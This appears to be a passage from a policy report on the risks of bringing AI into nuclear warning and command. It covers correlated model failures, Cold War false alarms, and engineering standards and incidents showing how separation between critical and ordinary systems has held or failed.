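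Asking more models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

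Testing models in pairs can also underestimate the risk that they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

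None of these percentages can be used as β in the two-sensor calculation. Exam questions often contain a tempting wrong answer, and a model that interprets infrared images may fail in different ways from one that answers legal questions. But the studies undermine the assumption that two assessments are independent if the models come from different companies. They also suggest that one model is a poor judge of another. Kim and colleagues found that when a model graded weaker models, it scored them too high, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

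### When sharing helps

The Pentagon has a good reply to much of this. Its joint command strategy calls for diverse communications and for eliminating single points of failure. Shared systems can provide extra routes for messages, more sensors and more data. They also have more users, who are likely to find faults sooner, and engineers can correct a fault everywhere with one update. A system that serves only nuclear forces might run for years before an unusual event exposes a problem.

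The reply is strongest for communications, because a message needs only one working route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dedicated nuclear link works 99 percent of the time and a shared conventional link works 95 percent of the time. If they fail independently, at least one works 99.95 percent of the time. If a single routing program controls both and fails once in 200 uses, reliability falls to about 99.45 percent, which is still better than the dedicated link alone. Sharing is less reliable than the dedicated link alone only if the program fails more than about once in 100 uses.

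Confirming an attack is different, because a second sensor is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Ten routes that carry the same false alarm provide no more evidence than one. A shared AI layer could still be worthwhile if it greatly reduced false alarms. In the earlier example, a layer with a 10 percent link would have to cut each sensor's false alarms from 10,000 to 10 to match two independent sensors. With a 1 percent link, it would have to cut them to 100.

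Proving that AI had achieved this would be very hard. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. In the example, engineers would have to wait through 100 million checks, on average, before two independent sensors gave a false alarm at the same time. They could simulate the checks much faster, but the result would then depend on whether the simulation included the strange events that fool both sensors.

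The benefit of faster repair depends on how engineers install updates. An update that reaches every system at once can fix or introduce a fault in all of them. If engineers update one warning channel and leave the other on the old software for a while, a bad update is less likely to cause errors in both.

Diversity can also help even when it falls well short of independence. Ron and colleagues combined their AI-written programs into every group of three and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one member made, but not those that two members shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting captured less than half of the gain independence would provide, and that using different models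 helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

Separate programs are especially useful when they disagree, because the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden. If their results differed, the signals turned red and the trains stopped. Nuclear warning has no such safe default, because treating every disagreement as a false alarm could mean ignoring a real attack. Officers would need evidence that neither program had processed to work out which one was right.

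## What happened when computers entered nuclear warning and command?

Between 1960 and 1980, American computers repeatedly gave officers false indications that a nuclear attack might be under way. None of those computers could order a launch. The faults began in support functions, such as a software test and a routine message for checking communication lines, and the resulting warnings reached the people who would advise a president.

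### The moon over Greenland

SAGE, the computerized air defense network, began operating in 1958. Officers still decided whether to attack a bomber, but the military soon came to depend on the computers. By the mid-1960s, NORAD wanted a system more likely to survive an attack. Its own history from the period describes a backup system that also relied on computers, originally planned as 34 control centers with a computer in each.

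Computers were next used in missile warning. In 1957, the Air Force told the designers of its new warning radars to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. But on October 5, 1960, days after the radar at Thule in Greenland began operating, it detected the rising moon and set off a level-five alarm, then the highest level, at NORAD. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history, explains that the radar used two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. The moon crossed the lower beam and then, 20 minutes later, the upper one. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the system predicted no impacts.

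Ray's account gives the alarm level but no percentage certainty, and it does not suggest that anybody at NORAD came close to believing the warning. A more dramatic version is popular. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) writes that the radar signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty.

Cost-cutting may have made the moon alarm more likely. The original plan gave Thule three tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but the Air Force saved money by opening the site without them. Construction of the first tracking radar began in the same month as the alarm.

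Engineers fixed the problem by keeping the moon's echoes out of the computer. Then vehicles and test equipment near the antennas caused false alarms, which were easy to dismiss because they appeared in only one beam. Satellites and their debris later crossed both beams, so engineers had to add another filter in July 1961. Each fix worked, but only against a known cause.

### November 1979: a test becomes an attack

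In 1979, NORAD was testing new software for the 427M system, the computers that processed missile warnings at its underground headquarters in Colorado. NORAD officials knew that testing on the working system was risky. They had asked for a separate computer, but their superiors refused for "lack of funds", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to declassified documents on the false alarms. The U.S. Space Force describes the test as a simulation of World War III that was supposed to use an offline backup system.

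On November 9, the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. The system automatically forwarded warnings to other command centers, so the attack also appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), STRATCOM's predecessor, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. According to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Their difficulty is understandable, since a good test of a warning system has to look like an attack.

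The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would include the president. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, but the president was not on board.

Officers discovered the mistake because SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, they noticed that the warning display did not match the sensor data. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, for example, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that officers conclusively rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

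The cause of the failure is uncertain. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. Four months later, however, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators had been unable to reproduce the exact failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Brown had told Carter that a repeat was no longer possible, because nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. But test data passed as real twice in March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that on March 5 the computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and transmitted test data as real, even though the organizers had notified everyone involved 72 hours in advance. A general was monitoring each test, staff recognized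 both errors quickly, and no forces reacted. The new precautions helped people respond to test data but did not keep it out of the warning system.

The best-known story about these alarms may be misdated. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was asleep at 3 a.m. when an aide called to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to wake the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour and the sudden jump in numbers fit the alarm of June 3, 1980, at least as well.

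### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980, a chip in the equipment that prepared them for transmission began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

The computers that analyzed the sensor data worked correctly, but the command posts' screens displayed the missile count in the message, so a fault in the communications equipment looked like a missile attack. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

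On May 28, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3. The table combines Brown's report to Carter, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), with *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) by Hart and Goldwater, two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee.

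| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines, then quickly 200. SAC calls NORAD, which sees none |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| Next few minutes | The screen clears, and SAC tells the crews to shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 long-range missiles |
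| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines; its duty officer soon calls a conference |
| Shortly afterward | A display shows 220 long-range missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| Later | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference, and a command plane takes off in the Pacific |
| 32 minutes | The conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

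All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers told the Senate investigators that they reached this conclusion because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers differed between command posts and did not change as they would in a real attack.

The people involved still did some strange things. To end the incident, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference so that everybody would know there was no attack. But the conference procedure included preparing the Pacific command plane, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours.

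NORAD then installed software to catch the error and ran the computers in the same configuration to find the cause. On June 6, the software failed to stop a new false alarm, and SAC's crews started their engines again. According to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the Pentagon's conference ended four minutes after the first false display. SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

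A chip failure that replaced zeros with 2s could explain a false count of 2,020 missiles, but not the 9,000 that one command post saw on May 28 or the 6 that another saw on June 6. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

The repairs dealt with the path the error had taken:

- NORAD replaced the imitation attack warnings with ordinary test messages, so a fault in a line check could no longer fill in a number of missiles.
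- New software compared each outgoing message with the data that went into it, and a new display showed NORAD what it was sending.
- The command posts kept a telephone line open so that people could quickly override a false display, as Brzezinski (1980), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Carter.
- SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers, under most conditions.

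The government still keeps some of the new instructions secret. It withheld them when it declassified the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025.

### What the investigators criticized

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war and that "in a real sense the total system worked properly". The record they collected partly supports this. In the 18 months to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, nearly seven a day. They also held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America and four threat assessment conferences, but never the final kind, which would have brought in the president.

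But the senators worried that officers who were busy tracing false data might respond badly if a real attack followed. They also disliked that the Air Force divided responsibility for warning equipment among several commands. They wanted one commander to manage the equipment, but recommended keeping the job of judging whether an attack was under way separate from the job of responding to it.

The senators also blamed the computers' obsolescence on slow purchasing rules. The General Accounting Office, as Congress's auditor was then called, disagreed. Its *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found no evidence that the rules had caused the false alarms, and attributed them to procedural errors and inadequate checks on outgoing messages.

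GAO traced the system's broader problems to a 1970 decision that forced NORAD to use standard military computers. The computers were not designed to process data in real time, and NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements because they did not have enough capacity. NORAD's programmers were spending nearly $3 million a year adapting the standard software to a job it was not built for. According to GAO, the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979. The simulated attack appeared on its displays two months later.

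A separate $16 million test facility finally opened after the alarms. GAO (1985) told Congress that the earlier false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". This is a harsher judgment than the senators', though "premature reactions" need not mean nuclear war. Starting bomber engines because of a broken chip was arguably premature, even if it was far from an attack.

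### Petrov, RYAN and Perimeter

The Soviet record is thinner because Moscow has released few documents. The story of Stanislav Petrov comes mainly from his own recollections and those of other officers. On September 26, 1983, he was on duty at the center that received data from a new satellite warning system when the system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of missile engines.

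Petrov could not launch anything, although he is often described as the man who saved the world. If he had endorsed the warning, other officers and the Soviet leadership would still have had to judge it. His decision was impressive because the political situation was tense. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the attack. The first argument worked because the false alarm was small, so it would not have helped the American officers in November 1979, whose screens showed a mass attack.

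Around the same time, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was using a computer to help judge whether the United States might attack. This effort, Operation RYAN, began in 1981 and was named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad looked for signs of preparation, such as government office lights on late at night and unusual blood drives.

A 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a computer model that combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model scored Soviet power against a fixed American score of 100. Its analysts thought a score of 60 would keep the Soviet Union safe from a first strike, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

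People had chosen the factors and weights behind the score, so it was less objective than it looked. The reports were biased too. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that KGB officers in the West sent alarming information because Moscow had asked for it, even though they did not believe it. Their superiors could then read those reports as evidence of an American plan.

Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took RYAN. RYAN's computer had no part in any launch decision, so using it would not have broken a pledge to keep humans in control. It was dangerous because it could make leaders expect an attack, and therefore more willing to believe a false warning.

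Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, had a more direct role. According to the National Security Archive, it would operate under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch special rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand*, the best-known account of Perimeter, reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the final step. This contradicts the legend that Perimeter was a doomsday machine that would launch by itself. Outsiders cannot confirm exactly how the system worked or how it has changed since. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said it still existed.

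The officers in the bunker were in the loop, but they would have been in a poor position to disagree because they would have had no contact with their leaders and equipment would have indicated that nuclear weapons were exploding above them. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, was uneasy about how few people held the launch orders and how much of the system was automatic.

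### What helped people reject the alarms?

People made the right judgments in these cases and are usually credited with preventing disaster, but they had help that an AI system might take away.

Most importantly, officers had evidence that the faulty equipment had not processed. In 1979 and 1980, they could compare NORAD's warning with direct readings from satellites and radars. The layout of the sensors also helped. In June 1978, a computer mistake at a radar triggered a threat assessment conference, but the radar was one of the last that a real missile would reach. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, wrote that this made an attack very unlikely from the start. If AI merged all the readings into one picture and the military removed the direct displays to reduce clutter, officers could no longer check a warning against the direct readings.

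The errors of June 1980 were also easy to recognize, because a screen would show 200 missiles, clear, and then show 2,020. The simulated attack of November 1979 was coherent because people had designed it, and it drew a stronger response, including fighters and the president's plane. Changes in procedure may explain some of this difference. Still, AI that fits readings into a plausible story could make mistakes that look more like the simulated attack than like the errors from the broken chip.

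It also helped that the United States and the Soviet Union were not in a direct military confrontation during either American alarm, although relations were bad in June 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan. An AI system could not cause such a confrontation by misreading a radar, but if it also analyzed intelligence, it could make leaders think one had begun, as RYAN might have done.

On October 3, 1979, a West Coast radar indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military aide, was on the emergency call and wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact passed.

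The object was part of an old rocket about to fall from orbit. Better software might have helped, because it could have compared the track with a catalog of falling objects within seconds. But if the military had used the saved time to launch sooner, the officer could not have waited to see whether anything exploded, which was one of his clues.

### When the safeguard is the problem

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that safeguards can cause accidents because they add parts and connections to systems that are already difficult to understand. The American alarms fit this argument well. NORAD ran its 1979 test to check that the warning software worked. The 1980 message was meant to detect broken communication lines. The alarm of June 6 came while NORAD was looking for the cause of the previous one. The conference intended to calm people contributed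 to a plane taking off.

Brown was more optimistic in 1979. He told Carter that the system had corrected errors before they could spread dangerously, and he thought backup sources of information and responsible people had worked as intended. But after June 1980, he wrote that the new alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

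Both men have a point. Many safeguards remained between these alarms and a nuclear launch, and the record shows that they stopped errors. But a handful of successes is weak evidence that a system is extremely safe. Even if each of four serious alarms had a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, there would be a one in 16 chance of getting through all four. The point holds even if the actual risk was far lower.

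Sagan also thought officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the design that let one small fault reach so many people. NORAD's repairs show that it did learn something about the design. But in a State Department (1979) memo, the Soviet specialist Marshall Shulman wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

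### Are old computers a fair guide to machine learning?

The history is a good guide to how errors spread. If a trained model had put the false numbers into NORAD's messages, the numbers would have reached the same screens and been exposed by the same independent data. Budget cuts could still force engineers to test on a live system, and officers would still feel pressure to follow a checklist when something looked wrong.

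This history is a poorer guide to the errors a trained model would make. Engineers could replace the faulty chip, and changing the message format prevented that particular failure from looking like an attack. A trained model can misread an unusual signal while all its parts are working. Retraining it on that signal may fix the mistake but can also change its answers to other signals, so engineers would have to test it again.

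The contrast between hand-written rules and machine learning is easy to exaggerate. The 427M system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and its engineers could not reproduce the 1979 failure even though people had written every rule. The moon alarm also shows that written rules can fail on something their programmers did not anticipate, which is a common complaint about machine learning.

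In 1985, GAO reported that NORAD's false events had continued despite the repairs. It also found that the software was hard to change because engineers had not separated the system's functions.

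## How do engineers separate critical functions, and why has separation failed?

In 1985, GAO found that engineers had not separated the functions of NORAD's software. By then, US regulations had for more than a decade required nuclear power plants to separate theirs. Chemical plants and aircraft have similar rules. In each industry, a few functions have to work even when the equipment around them fails, and engineers have found ways to stop cheaper or more complicated equipment from interfering with them. These methods have a decent record of protecting machines that act, but they do less for people who have to make decisions based on what a machine shows them.

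### Separate systems in power and chemical plants

A nuclear reactor has two sets of automatic equipment. The control system keeps the power, pressure and water level where the operators want them. The protection system shuts the reactor down if readings become dangerous, which engineers call a scram. It has a much simpler job than the control system, since it mostly compares a few measurements with fixed limits.

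General Design Criterion 24, a federal regulation for nuclear reactors, requires plants to separate their protection and control systems. If a single part fails, whether it belongs to the control system alone or is shared by both systems, the remaining equipment must still meet every requirement for protection. The systems may be connected as long as this doesn't significantly impair safety. The criterion was still in force in August 2026, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

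IEEE 603, a standard from an engineering association, sets out the detailed requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, has made it binding. According to NRC guidance, the edition a plant must follow depends partly on when it got its license. In a statement quoted by the news site OODA Loop (2003), the NRC summarized its rules as requiring safety-related systems "to be isolated or have send-only communication" with others. A send-only link lets the protection system send readings to an office computer but prevents the office computer from sending anything back.

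IEEE 603 also classifies equipment as safety equipment if it does both a safety job and an ordinary job, or if it isolates safety systems from other systems. Under such a rule, a program that cleaned up radar data for both missile defense and nuclear warning would have to meet the requirements for nuclear warning, whichever office had paid for it.

Separation is expensive, and the NRC doesn't require it everywhere. Its guidance for research reactors and similar small facilities is based on the principle that most of them pose little risk to the public even if their protection systems share equipment with other systems.

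Chemical plants follow the same idea under IEC 61511, an international standard. US workplace regulators treat the American version as recognized good practice, though the standard isn't itself a law. A plant's ordinary control system might regulate the heat under a pressure vessel. A separate safety system, with its own pressure sensor, controller and valve, cuts off the heat if the pressure gets too high. The company has to keep the ordinary system separate enough that faults in it can't compromise the safety system, unless it builds the ordinary system to IEC 61511 as well.

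A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the extra sensor helps. Suppose the ordinary controls fail dangerously once every ten years, and the safety system fails one in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 10,000 years. If 5 percent of the control failures come from a faulty sensor that the safety system also uses, both fail together about once in 200 years.

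### Sharing a computer on an aircraft

Every extra computer adds weight to an aircraft, so modern aircraft often run several programs on one machine and use a method called partitioning to keep them apart. ARINC 653, an industry standard, defines how the operating system does this.

Each program gets its own area of memory, and the hardware blocks it from writing anywhere else. Each program also gets fixed slots of processor time. In a 100-millisecond cycle, a flight display might get 40 milliseconds, navigation 30 and maintenance logging 20. If the logging program gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own 20 milliseconds, and the other programs run as usual. Programs can exchange data only through channels that engineers set up in advance.

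ARINC 653 is not a regulation. A separate US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular covers how manufacturers develop shared computers and get them approved.

Partitioning makes sharing much safer, but it doesn't check whether the data is correct. If the navigation program sends a wrong altitude through a permitted channel, the display will show that altitude, on time and without corruption. In a nuclear warning center, partitions could stop an AI logistics program from crashing the warning software, but a mislabeled radar track could still reach that software through an approved channel.

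### Grading tools by the harm they could do

Aviation also has rules for the programs engineers use to write flight software and the programs they use to check it. A mistake in either kind could end up in an aircraft. These tools are probably the closest engineering equivalent to upstream functions, because they influence a critical system without being part of it.

DO-178C is the main standard for flight software. Manufacturers can use another method, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells those that choose DO-178C to follow it in full. The standard grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. Failure of Level A software could contribute to a catastrophe, while failure of Level D software would have only minor effects.

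A tool needs formal approval, called qualification, when it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualification is meant to provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" the tool replaces, according to a passage of the standard quoted in *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, by the software company LDRA. How much evidence the manufacturer must provide depends on the level of the flight software and on what a mistake in the tool could do. Tool qualification levels range from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least.

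| What a mistake in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft, because the tool's output becomes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Let an error escape, when engineers also use the tool's result to justify dropping some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Let an error escape, when engineers drop nothing else | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

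A program that automatically turns a design into flight code belongs in the top row because its mistakes introduce new errors. A program that checks whether code follows the company's style rules belongs in the bottom row because its mistakes leave existing errors in place, where other checks might still catch them.

The 1992 version of the standard had only two classes, tools that develop software and tools that verify it. The 2011 version split the verification tools in two, which added the middle row. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several "verification filters", and that a company that uses a tool's result to skip another check in effect removes a filter. The tool then has to be good enough to make up for the loss.

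Suppose an aircraft's software contains 1,000 errors. A checking tool finds 95 percent of them, which leaves 50, and human reviewers then find 80 percent of those, which leaves 10. If the company trusts the tool enough to skip the review, 50 errors stay in the aircraft, even though the tool works as well as before. The tool would have to find 99 percent of the errors to leave only 10. The danger of the tool therefore depends partly on what people stop doing because they have it.

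Even at the lowest level of qualification, the company that uses the tool must write down what it needs the tool to do, install it on the computers where staff will use it, and test it there. At TQL-4, somebody must also describe every function of the tool, including functions the company doesn't need, and verify that the tool matches the description. The description must cover how the tool can fail and how it should respond. At TQL-1, testers must exercise even the outside components that the tool relies on, such as file-handling routines.

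Qualification also covers only one tool in one setting. Pothon notes that companies claim qualification separately for each aircraft system, and the FAA expects them to analyze the effects of any change to the tool or the environment where it runs. A tool that an older review approved as a verification tool may need a new qualification if it now falls in the middle row.

### What the aviation grades would mean for nuclear warning

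These rules don't apply to nuclear advice, but they could plausibly be borrowed for it. DO-330, which sets out how to qualify a tool, was also intended for use in other industries, provided that each industry defined its own classes. If a mistaken launch counts as a catastrophe, a nuclear command's warning and planning tools would be supporting Level A work.

| Use of a trained model | Aviation equivalent | Level |
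|---|---|---|
| It writes strike options, or deletes radar tracks before officers see them | Its output becomes part of the product | TQL-1 |
| It flags doubtful tracks, and the command cuts the staff who used to look for them | A checker that replaces another check | TQL-4 |
| It flags doubtful tracks, and the same staff still look at everything | A checker that replaces nothing else | TQL-5 |

A warning filter that deletes tracks belongs in the top row, although it sounds like a checking tool. In aviation, a checking tool examines code without changing it. The filter decides what goes on the screen, so its output is the picture officers work from. An engineer could move it to a lower class by having it mark suspicious tracks instead of removing them, but the screen would be more cluttered.

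A government could try to avoid qualifying an AI tool by saying that an officer reviews all of its output, since aviation doesn't require qualification when people verify what a tool produces. But verification under DO-178C is a planned activity with criteria and records, and an officer who glances at an alert for a few seconds before passing it on doesn't meet that standard. Even the West Point cadets sometimes followed the AI when it was wrong.

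The aviation grades may also be too lenient for checking tools. They treat an error that a tool misses as much less serious than one it inserts, because an aircraft program goes through many other checks, often over months or years. A missile warning might get three checks in five minutes.

### Three American nuclear plants

On January 25, 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Plant staff believed that a firewall protected their network, according to another report on OODA Loop (2003). The firewall did block the type of traffic that the worm used, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a leased data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm spread from the consultant's company over that line to the corporate network, and from there to the plant.

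The NRC (2003) reported in a notice to plant operators that the worm's traffic clogged the network and the screens that summarize the reactor's safety readings went down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant's main process computer was unavailable for more than six hours. The control and protection functions kept working, and the safety screens had an analog backup. The reactor had already been shut down for almost a year because of a hole in its lid.

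The company then documented every outside connection and installed a firewall between the office network and the plant. It also installed a Microsoft patch that had been available for six months. A year earlier, the NRC had warned plants about connections that bypass network protections, but the IT staff who handled the warning had not told the plant's computer engineers about their work.

Operators use both failed systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but an NRC spokesman told CBS News that neither formally counts as safety equipment. The strictest rules covered the machinery that shuts down the reactor but not the screens that help people understand an accident. A pledge that covers only the launch decision similarly leaves out the systems that inform that decision.

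On August 19, 2006, both pumps that circulate water through the core of Unit 3 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama stopped. That left the reactor at high power with little flow, a condition in which it can become unstable, and the operators shut it down by hand. The pumps' controllers had stopped responding because of too much traffic on the plant's internal network (NRC, 2007), so the failure needed no outside connection. Every device on such a network has to read each broadcast message, even one meant for another device, and a flood of messages can make a device freeze.

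A controller for water-cleaning equipment on the same network failed at the same time. Investigators never settled whether it had caused the flood of network traffic or failed because of it. The plant disconnected the pump controllers before restarting and later put firewalls in front of the vulnerable devices. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2007) ruled out a cyberattack because the control network was physically and electrically independent of networks that connect to the outside. That separation kept outsiders out, but two important pumps still depended on every other device on the network working properly.

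Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reports that on March 7, 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated a computer on the business network that collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. The engineer didn't know that the new software synchronized data in both directions. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The reactor shut down automatically and stayed off for 48 hours.

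Krebs writes that the safety systems misread the missing data as a drop in cooling water. However, the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records that the reactor lost its supply of feedwater and that the water level fell to about 90 inches above the fuel before emergency pumps restored it. So the drop was probably real, and the reset more likely disturbed the equipment that supplied the water than caused a false reading. The plant notified the NRC on the day of the shutdown, while the cause was still under investigation, which may be why the accounts differ.

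At Hatch, the division between the business and control networks was supposed to be a barrier, but technicians already knew that data could cross it both ways. "We just had not implemented corrective action," a company spokeswoman told Krebs. Afterward, engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

### A Jeep and a refinery

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. They got in through the entertainment unit, which had a cellular connection. The unit's main chip couldn't send commands to the brakes or transmission. A second chip connected it to the car's control network, but that chip's normal software didn't pass such commands along. Miller and Valasek replaced this software with a modified version, which the car accepted without checking who had made it.

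The researchers cut the Jeep's transmission while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and they could also disable the brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles for a software update, and the cellular carrier blocked the connection the researchers had used. The Jeep did have a barrier, but it was software that anyone with access to the entertainment unit could replace.

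The 2017 Triton attack targeted a safety system directly. Hackers broke into a refinery, reportedly in Saudi Arabia, and reached the workstation that engineers used to program its safety controllers. These controllers were the kind of independent shutdown system that IEC 61511 describes. They also had a physical key that had to be in the "program" position before anyone could change their software. Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, later said the key had been left in that position.

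In charges unsealed in 2022, the US Justice Department alleged that the hackers designed the malware to disable the safety system. The malware caused a fault instead, and the controllers shut the refinery down twice. A more skillful attack might have left the controllers looking normal while they did nothing. Schneider told its customers to isolate their safety networks and to turn the controller key to "program" only while making changes.

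### Absent, bypassed or open to data

| Case | What was wrong with the barrier | What happened to the safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | A consultant's line went around the firewall, and there was no other between office and plant | Unaffected |
| Browns Ferry | Nothing limited traffic inside the network | Unaffected; operators shut the reactor down by hand |
| Hatch | A two-way data link crossed it, and staff knew | Worked automatically |
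| Jeep | Attackers could rewrite the software it was made of | Researchers could interfere with it |
| Triton | Somebody left the key in the open position | Compromised, but it failed safely |

Convenience explains part of this. The consultant needed a connection, and leaving a key in the "program" position saves a walk to the cabinet, though nobody has published the reason it was left there. The network at Browns Ferry had no internal barrier. Hatch is the clearest case of a barrier that engineers had never extended to data. The office computer had no authority over the reactor, but it could change numbers that the control system used.

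Hatch is therefore the closest parallel to a database that nuclear and conventional systems share.

The three power plants also provide evidence *for* separation. In each, something went wrong in equipment outside the protection system, and the protection system was unharmed. Criterion 24 seems to have worked as intended. But three cases can't show how often that happens, and all three were easy to notice because screens went dark or pumps stopped. If bad data had moved a reading by 2 percent, the plant might never have found out, and no notice would have been issued.

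### Can a trained model do a safety job?

Few of the older safety standards ban machine learning outright, but most are very hard for a trained model to satisfy. DO-178C, for example, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but a trained model has no particular line of code for a requirement such as "ignore the moon". The FAA circular recognizes supplements to the standard for three other programming techniques, but none for machine learning.

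Tool qualification would be difficult too. TQL-4 requires a description of every function of the tool, which nobody can give for a general-purpose language model. TQL-5 covers only the functions that the user needs, so a model might qualify as a simple checker long before it could qualify to write part of the product.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, lists AI fault correction as "not recommended" at every safety level except the lowest. This is weaker than a ban, because an engineer can still use the technique with a detailed justification.

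Newer documents are meant to set conditions for using AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI by its relation to a safety function. The AI can be part of the function, help engineers develop it, affect it indirectly from outside, or be separated enough to have no effect on it. Most upstream functions would fall into the third group, which the pledges on nuclear weapons rarely mention. The report is non-binding guidance.

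Other rules cover particular industries. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning. Europe's aviation regulator published guidance in 2024 for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. The same year, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom advised developers to consider how autonomous an AI system is and how bad its failure would be.

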